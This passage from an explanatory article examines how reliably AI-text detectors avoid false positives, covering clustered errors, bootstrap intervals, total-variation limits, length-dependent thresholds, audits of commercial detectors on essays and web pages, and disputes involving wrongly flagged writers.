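where *m* is the number of human texts per source and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two texts from the same source. Take 3,000 essays, ten from each of 300 students, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the essays carry about as much information as 3,000 / 3.7, or 811, independent ones. With no false positives, the upper bound on the FPR is then roughly 0.37% instead of 0.1%. If ρ were 1, the ten essays by each student would all be right or all be wrong, and the test would be worth only 300 texts.

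The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no false positives, because there are no errors to correlate. They could estimate it at a looser threshold that produces some errors, or more cautiously use the number of students, rather than essays, as the sample size. This calculation may also need a different grouping from the cross-validation folds. For example, in a dataset with one human and four machine answers to each prompt, grouping by prompt leaves one human text per group, but the same few people may have written all the human answers.

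### Resampling whole groups

The design effect assumes groups of similar size and needs a value for ρ. When a test has at least a handful of errors, the bootstrap avoids both. It estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. From the test set's *G* groups, draw *G* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the texts in each drawn group, as many times as the group was drawn, and calculate the FPR and TPR.
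3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Drawing single texts instead would treat texts from the same source as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. In the Pangram test, for example, the researchers had 23 rewrites of each of 400 papers. To compare scientific fields, they resampled papers and kept each paper's rewrites together, because 9,200 rewrites of 400 papers provide less information than rewrites of 9,200 different papers.

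An interval for a calibrated detector should also reflect the uncertainty in its threshold. Ozaman therefore resampled the calibration passages as well in every round and reset the threshold each time. This gave an interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for the FPR of 0.8%. Treating the threshold as exact would have given roughly 0.4% to 1.4% for the 1,530 human test passages. Ozaman points out that even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the procedure resampled individual passages and the calibration passages came from only seven topic clusters.

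The bootstrap fails when the test has no false positives, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three, applied to the number of groups, works better in that case.

### The limit set by total variation distance

However a developer sets the threshold, the overlap between human and machine text limits what any detector can do. Let *H*(*x*) be the probability that a person writes the text *x*, and *M*(*x*) the probability that the generator produces it. The total variation distance between the two is

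TV = ½ Σ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|,

summed over all possible texts. It is 0 if people and the generator produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. It also equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that *M* and *H* give to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set. *M* gives that set a probability equal to the TPR, and *H* gives it a probability equal to the FPR, so

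TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

At 1% FPR, a TV of 0.1 limits the TPR to 11%, and a TPR of 80% requires a TV of at least 0.79.

Some researchers had used this bound to argue that detection becomes impossible as generators improve. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that TV grows with the amount of text. For example, if a feature occurs in 55% of a generator's sentences and 45% of human ones, independently of the other sentences, TV is 0.1 for one sentence, about 0.68 for 100, and about 0.96 for 400. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, with independent samples, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as long as the distributions differ at all. They have in mind cases such as a social media account with many posts. An essay is one fairly short sample, and its sentences depend on each other, so it may not contain enough evidence.

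The bound can also be too high at a strict threshold. A detector that flags every text for which *M*(*x*) is greater than *H*(*x*) reaches the largest possible difference between TPR and FPR, but its FPR may be well above 1%. In the example with 100 sentences, the bound allows a TPR of 69% at 1% FPR. The best possible detector at that FPR flags texts in which at least 57 sentences have the feature, and it catches only about 38% of the machine texts.

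The bound isn't enough to determine how well current detectors work, because nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between real human and machine writing. Test results only show that TV is at least the measured true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the grant abstracts and their regenerated versions, TV is at least 0.993, so overlap between the two kinds of text hardly limited detection. TV may still be large when a detector does poorly, since a better one might do better on the same texts.

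*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the bound to individual writers. A 1% FPR is an average, and a student whose style is unusually close to a generator's may face a much higher rate. If a university insists on an FPR of at most 1% for every student, and the closest student's writing is at a TV of 0.05 from the generator's, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. If instead 10% of students are that close and the detector catches 80% of machine texts, the average FPR must be at least 10% × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%.

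Garland's mathematics is sound, but the inputs are illustrative, and Garland says the real values are unknown. Measured error rates can rule out some values. In the grant-abstract study, any author whose writing was within 0.05 of the machine text would have had an FPR of at least 95%. The overall FPR was 0.56%, so such authors can have written no more than about 0.6% of the abstracts. The overlap between human and machine text could be far greater for student essays, or for machine text edited to sound human.

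### Thresholds for short texts

Many detectors average a statistic over a text's tokens. Averages of few tokens vary more, so the scores of short human texts are more spread out, and more of them exceed a threshold set on long texts. Janga and Zhan derive the size of the effect. If a threshold has an FPR of α at *n*₀ tokens, and the average human score doesn't change with length, its FPR at *n* tokens is

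1 − Φ(*z* √(*n*/*n*₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 1%, *z* is 2.33. The FPR then rises to 5% at half the original length and 12% at a quarter of it.

Janga and Zhan tested this on encyclopedia, news and product-review texts with three zero-shot detectors. They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% at 200 tokens, then shortened the texts. For comparison, they set a separate threshold for each length. The table gives the results for Binoculars and for a simple detector that uses the average log-likelihood of the tokens under GPT-2.

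| Tokens | Binoculars, FPR with 200-token threshold | Log-likelihood, FPR with 200-token threshold | Binoculars, TPR with own threshold | Log-likelihood, TPR with own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

At 10 tokens, Binoculars flagged nearly six times as many human texts as intended. The formula predicts a false positive rate (FPR) of 36%. A calculation from the measured spread of the scores gives 29%, so the scores of short texts evidently vary less than the formula assumes. Log-likelihood flagged fewer human texts than intended, because GPT-2 predicts words less well when it has little preceding text, which makes short human passages look less predictable, and therefore more human, than long ones. A user who saw only the low FPR might not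 notice that the detector had almost stopped catching machine text.

Separate thresholds corrected the FPR, which averaged between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length over 300 random divisions of the documents. In a single division, it typically varied by up to 1.7 points either way. This method is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the ranks of calibration scores, as in the rule above, without assuming a particular distribution. Its guarantee requires new human texts to be exchangeable with the calibration texts, meaning that neither kind tends to rank higher. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) had already proposed a separate threshold for each interval of length, and found that detection performance depended on the width of the intervals. Janga and Zhan confirm that wide intervals cause problems. With one Binoculars threshold for all lengths from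 10 to 100 tokens, the FPR was 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

A short text can contain too little evidence for a verdict even when the threshold is correct, so Janga and Zhan add an abstention rule. For each text length, they estimate the TPR and its confidence interval. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen minimum, the detector returns "insufficient evidence" instead of a verdict. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. A weakness of the rule is that a small sample of machine texts gives a wide interval with a high upper end, so the detector abstains less often when its TPR is less certain. Comparing the lower end with the minimum would avoid this.

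These are older zero-shot detectors. Fine-tuned detectors can do much better on short texts, but their thresholds also depend on length. At a threshold of 0.5, Ozaman's mDeBERTa flagged 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words, compared with 7.6% of full ones. This was partly because the machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so the detector learned to associate short length with machine text. The threshold calibrated on full passages reduced the share of 50-word human passages flagged to 1.0%, but it also reduced the TPR on 50-word machine texts from 99.5% to 67.5%.

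A single threshold averages over other properties besides length, including genre. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood threshold had a false positive rate close to the intended 5% for the three kinds of text combined, but it flagged 13.2% of the human-written encyclopedia passages and 0.8% of the human-written news. Separate thresholds for each combination of length and genre would correct this, but each would need its own few hundred human texts.

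## How detectors perform on real-world text

Most of the experiments so far tested detectors that researchers had trained or calibrated themselves. Instructors and editors usually buy a finished detector whose developer has already chosen the training data and often the threshold.

In an audit, the auditor gives the detector texts of known origin and counts its mistakes. This measures the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of machine texts the detector misses. But the auditor has to produce the machine text, and a passage generated from a simple prompt may be easier to recognise than one a student generated and then reworked.

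The other design uses text from before ChatGPT came out, so nearly every flag is a false positive. The check on grant abstracts from fiscal 2022 worked this way. The main advantage is that the human text can come from the population that matters, such as earlier applicants to the same university. This design can't measure how much machine text a detector misses, or how it treats human writing from 2026, which may have changed now that people read machine text every day.

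### An audit of four detectors

Jabarian and Imas took their 1,992 human passages from public datasets and used only text from before 2020. The passages were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four generators wrote the counterparts, matched in topic and length. Three of the detectors were commercial (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI), and the fourth was OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results were:

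| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 text missed | Claude Opus 4 text missed | Claude Sonnet 4 text missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram flagged none of the human passages. By the rule of three, its true false positive rate on such text could still be as high as 0.15%, or higher if many of the novel excerpts come from the same few books. OpenAI's detector flagged nearly all the passages, both human and machine-written. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 across genres and generators, so a better threshold would not have made it reliable.

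OriginalityAI's misses, by contrast, were mostly a matter of the threshold. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every genre and generator, but many machine texts scored below 0.5. Jabarian and Imas also found the threshold that maximised TPR minus FPR for each detector and genre. For OriginalityAI on novels, it was 0.0032. With these tuned thresholds, the highest error rates in any genre were:

| Detector | Highest FPR | Highest FNR |
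|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 77.8% | 51.0% |

These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used to test the detectors. Pangram's threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.0021, and hardly any user would treat a score that low as a sign of machine text.

The first version of the paper, from August 2025, opened with the tuned figures. In it, Jabarian and Imas called the thresholds "detector-optimized", which could suggest that the vendors had chosen them. The newer version, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in September 2025, starts with AUROC and fixed thresholds and calls the tuned ones "Youden-optimized", after the statistic they maximise. The error rates by genre are the same in both. (Both versions also say in the text that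 the RoBERTa detector's FPR was about 30–69%, although their tables give 78% for news.)

Detectors did worse on passages of under 50 words. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the short human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. OriginalityAI rejected some of these texts as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left that detector out of the comparison. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the percentages imply that this was only two passages out of nine. At least one of the short machine texts, printed in the paper, is a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to write a counterpart to a tasteless joke from a blog, but it declined to write such jokes. Refusals are easy to recognise as machine text, so any others in the collection would make the detectors look better than they are.

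Jabarian and Imas then ran the machine text through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten text in any combination of genre and generator. OriginalityAI missed up to 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

### A cap of 0.5% on false positives

Scores from different vendors aren't comparable. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution choose a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and set each detector's threshold to meet it. The table shows how much machine text each detector missed under two caps, as a range across the four generators.

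| Detector | Missed with a cap of 0.5% | Missed with a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.8% |

Pangram missed fewer machine-written texts under the 0.5% cap on false positives than it did with a threshold of 0.5, because meeting the cap exactly meant lowering the threshold. Jabarian and Imas conclude that it is the only one of the four detectors to meet a strict cap without losing accuracy.

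GPTZero's 100% miss rate on these passages looks worse than it is. Its FPR was 0.71%, or about 14 human passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those 14 evidently shared the top score with most of the machine text, so GPTZero could avoid flagging them only by flagging nothing. If five of them had scored low, it would have met the 0.5% cap and missed very little. A cap is a sensible way for an institution to state its tolerance for false accusations, but a ranking at one cap can depend on a handful of texts. The institution would also have to set the threshold on its own human texts.

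### What an auditor can't see

An auditor of a commercial detector doesn't know what the vendor trained it on. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from well-known collections such as Project Gutenberg and Yelp's reviews, so a vendor could easily have trained on some of them. A detector trained on a passage labelled human will probably not flag it. Jabarian and Imas generated the machine passages for the audit, so any overlap is more likely to have lowered the FPR than the FNR.

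Researchers can measure the effect when a detector's training data is public. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a model that Pangram had released with its training data. The model had been trained on part of one benchmark and was nearly perfect on the rest of it. Excluding that benchmark from the evaluation lowered the model's true positive rate on English machine text from 89.9% to 72.5%.

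Overlap can also cause false positives, at least in zero-shot detectors. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Johnston that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which such detectors treat as a sign of machine text. That might explain why, in late 2022, a detector classified a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

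### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each included about five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so the essays from 2020 to 2022 could be used to test for false positives.

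GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The user therefore has to decide which labels count as flagging a text as AI. GPTZero provided free access for the study.

| Labels counted as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2020–2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
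| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% | 60.0% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | 71.5% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 45.9% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63.0% |

Counting "mixed" labels as positives and accepting results at any confidence level raised GPTZero's false positive rate from 1–3 per thousand essays to 10–16 per thousand. For Pangram, counting "mixed" labels had an even larger effect by itself. An admissions office using the loosest rule would have wrongly flagged about one in 17 honest applicants.

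The applicant rates are higher because each applicant had about five essays, any of which could be flagged. GPTZero's loosest rule flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020. If errors on one person's essays were independent, it would have flagged 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8%, of applicants. It actually flagged 6.4%, so the errors hardly clustered by applicant. An instructor who checks five essays by each student over a term should therefore expect to flag a share of innocent students nearly five times the FPR per essay.

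Some of these flags may have been correct. Pangram labeled 11.9% of the 2022 texts "AI" or "mixed", compared with 6.3% and 7.2% in the two years before, and chance would not easily explain a difference that large. Isley and colleagues assume that hardly any applicants used language models that year, but a few may have used early writing tools built on them.

The rates were measured on cleaned text. Software had converted the application files to text, so Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting before running the detectors. Cleaning changed the label of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from "AI" to something else. An admissions office that skipped this step would get different results from the same detector.

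### Writers who are not native speakers

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 experiment, described by Schnell, in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged only about three of the same essays, so their errors must have been correlated.

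The essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable to a language model. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and more familiar constructions, and several early detectors relied on predictability directly or indirectly. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average FPR fell to 11.6%.

Later tests did not find the same bias. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native writers. But Jiang and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of essay, so the study shows that a detector can avoid the bias but doesn't establish that commercial detectors do.

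The admissions study is closer to real use, since it tested commercial detectors on essays that people had submitted. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, GPTZero's strictest label flagged only about 30 of the applicants from before ChatGPT, too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive program also have time to revise, unlike people taking the TOEFL. The study is good evidence that an FPR near 61% no longer applies to such writers and these detectors, but weaker evidence that the two groups face equal risks.

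### Web pages from before 2022

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million web pages to find out how much of the web is machine text. The pages came from 71 snapshots of the web taken between 2019 and 2026 by the archive Common Crawl. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 gave them a very large collection of almost entirely human text.

They used the open Pangram model and Binoculars, and set each threshold for an FPR of 1% on human text from a benchmark. On the older web pages, the rates were several times higher:

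| English pages from before 2022 | Number of pages | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1,336,683 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 270,147 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 727,671 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English only, .com addresses | 829,996 | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu addresses | 15,849 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English and another language | about 433,000 | 28.5% | 2.8% |

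Binoculars did worst on short pages, as expected for a score averaged over few tokens, while the open Pangram model did worst on long ones. A page can count as bilingual just because its menu or footer is in a second language, so the 28.5% figure for bilingual pages isn't evidence about bilingual writers.

To check that these flags really were errors, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a random 20,100 of the older pages. It flagged two. Neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. (Pangram provided credits for the study but did not direct it.)

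### Why false positives should be counted by source

The web study's false positives also clustered by website. Visokay and colleagues suggest that the open detector was reacting to site templates (the menus and stock text repeated on every page) rather than to the writing.

Suppose a test has 1,000 human-written pages, ten from each of 100 websites, and the detector wrongly flags 50 of them. The false positive rate is 5% whether those pages come from 50 different sites or are all the pages from five sites. In the first case, half of the site owners have one page flagged. In the second, five owners have all ten of their pages flagged and the other 95 have none. Only counting the flagged pages by site distinguishes the two cases.

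Clustering also makes the 5% estimate less certain (the design effect). With 1,000 independent pages, the 95% interval would be about 3.7% to 6.5%. If the detector classifies each site's pages either all correctly or all incorrectly, the interval widens to about 1.6% to 11.3%.

Visokay and colleagues left an effect for each website out of their statistical model because estimating half a million of them would have taken too much computing. They expect the omission to make little difference to their estimates for groups of pages, but it probably makes the intervals too narrow.

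In the admissions essays, by contrast, counting by person made a difference even though errors barely clustered. Researchers can't know in advance which pattern they will find, so they should report the false positive rate both per text and per source.

### Correcting a total

A high FPR does less harm when the aim is to estimate how common machine text is, because researchers can correct for it. If a detector flags a share *q* of all pages, the estimated share of machine text is

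(*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a detector with a false positive rate of 4.5% and a true positive rate of 72.5% flags 10% of pages, then about 8.1% of pages are estimated to be machine text. Using the inflated true positive rate of 89.9% would lower the estimate to 6.4%, so training overlap would make it about a fifth too low. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

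The correction works only for totals. It can't identify which of the flagged pages are mistakes.

### Detector, text and date

The large differences between these results come mainly from the choice of detector. On the same 20,100 web pages, Pangram's open model had a false positive rate of 7.9%, and its commercial model had a rate of 0.01%. Good results for a company's commercial product therefore don't carry over to its open model, and they may not carry over to the product's next version. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram's release of May 2025, Isley and colleagues tested version 3.1, and Visokay and colleagues tested version 4, all within about a year and a half.

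The highest false positive rates came from older detectors, OpenAI's from 2019 and the seven from 2023. The commercial detectors in the later tests all had much lower rates. But a recent detector can still have a high rate, as the open Pangram model did on bilingual pages (28.5%).

For the best commercial detectors, the kind of text now seems to affect how often they miss machine text more than how often they wrongly flag human text. Pangram missed less than 3% of the machine passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, which generators had written from scratch. Visokay and colleagues' figures imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of machine texts on the RAID benchmark, and it missed 29% of machine texts in languages other than English. In earlier tests, Pangram labeled 45.2% of AI-rewritten health-science abstracts as fully human. A "human" result from such a detector is therefore weaker evidence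 than a flag, especially for rewritten text.

Requiring two different detectors to agree can reduce false positives. The open Pangram model and Binoculars made almost independent errors on human pages, and both flagged the same page in only 0.3% of the 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Requiring agreement also misses more machine text, since the two jointly flagged only 58% of the machine texts in RAID. Agreement helps much less when detectors work in similar ways. For example, all seven detectors tested on TOEFL essays wrongly flagged the same 18.

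### Disputes over flagged writers

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience in nonfiction, told Johnston that a prospective client had rejected a writing sample because several detectors had flagged it. McGraw denies using AI. The client confirmed that she had screened the sample but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. Outsiders can't settle such a case from the text. Agreement among several detectors adds little evidence unless we know how often those detectors make the same mistake, and even a low FPR produces many wrong flags where machine text is rare.

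In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review a few days after the award. According to Visokay and colleagues, a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The winner denies using AI, and the organisers had not announced a conclusion when the web study came out.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Johnston that the company's detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts, which fits the audit's results for short reviews. Johnston also cites a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate. It recognised AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 where a person had rewritten machine text. With only 40 papers of each kind, the true rate for each kind could be anywhere from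 about 80% to 98%.

The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, said in May 2026 that the use of detectors "creates an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". It also worries that detectors miss some machine text, because readers may lose trust in publishers that let it through. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, already has to deal with machine text. Monthly submissions rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to twice that in February 2023, and Clarke had to close the magazine to submissions for a time. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings themselves. He adds that a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting a story without accusing its writer protects the writer's reputation, but a wrongly flagged writer still loses the sale and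 may never learn why.

Giving up detectors would not end false suspicion, because editors who rely on their own judgement make mistakes too. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI. Measured against those labels, the officers' AUROC was 0.70. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for the essays' quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged them.

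McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of seeming human. If many writers do the same, human text from before ChatGPT will become less useful for estimating how often detectors flag human writing today.
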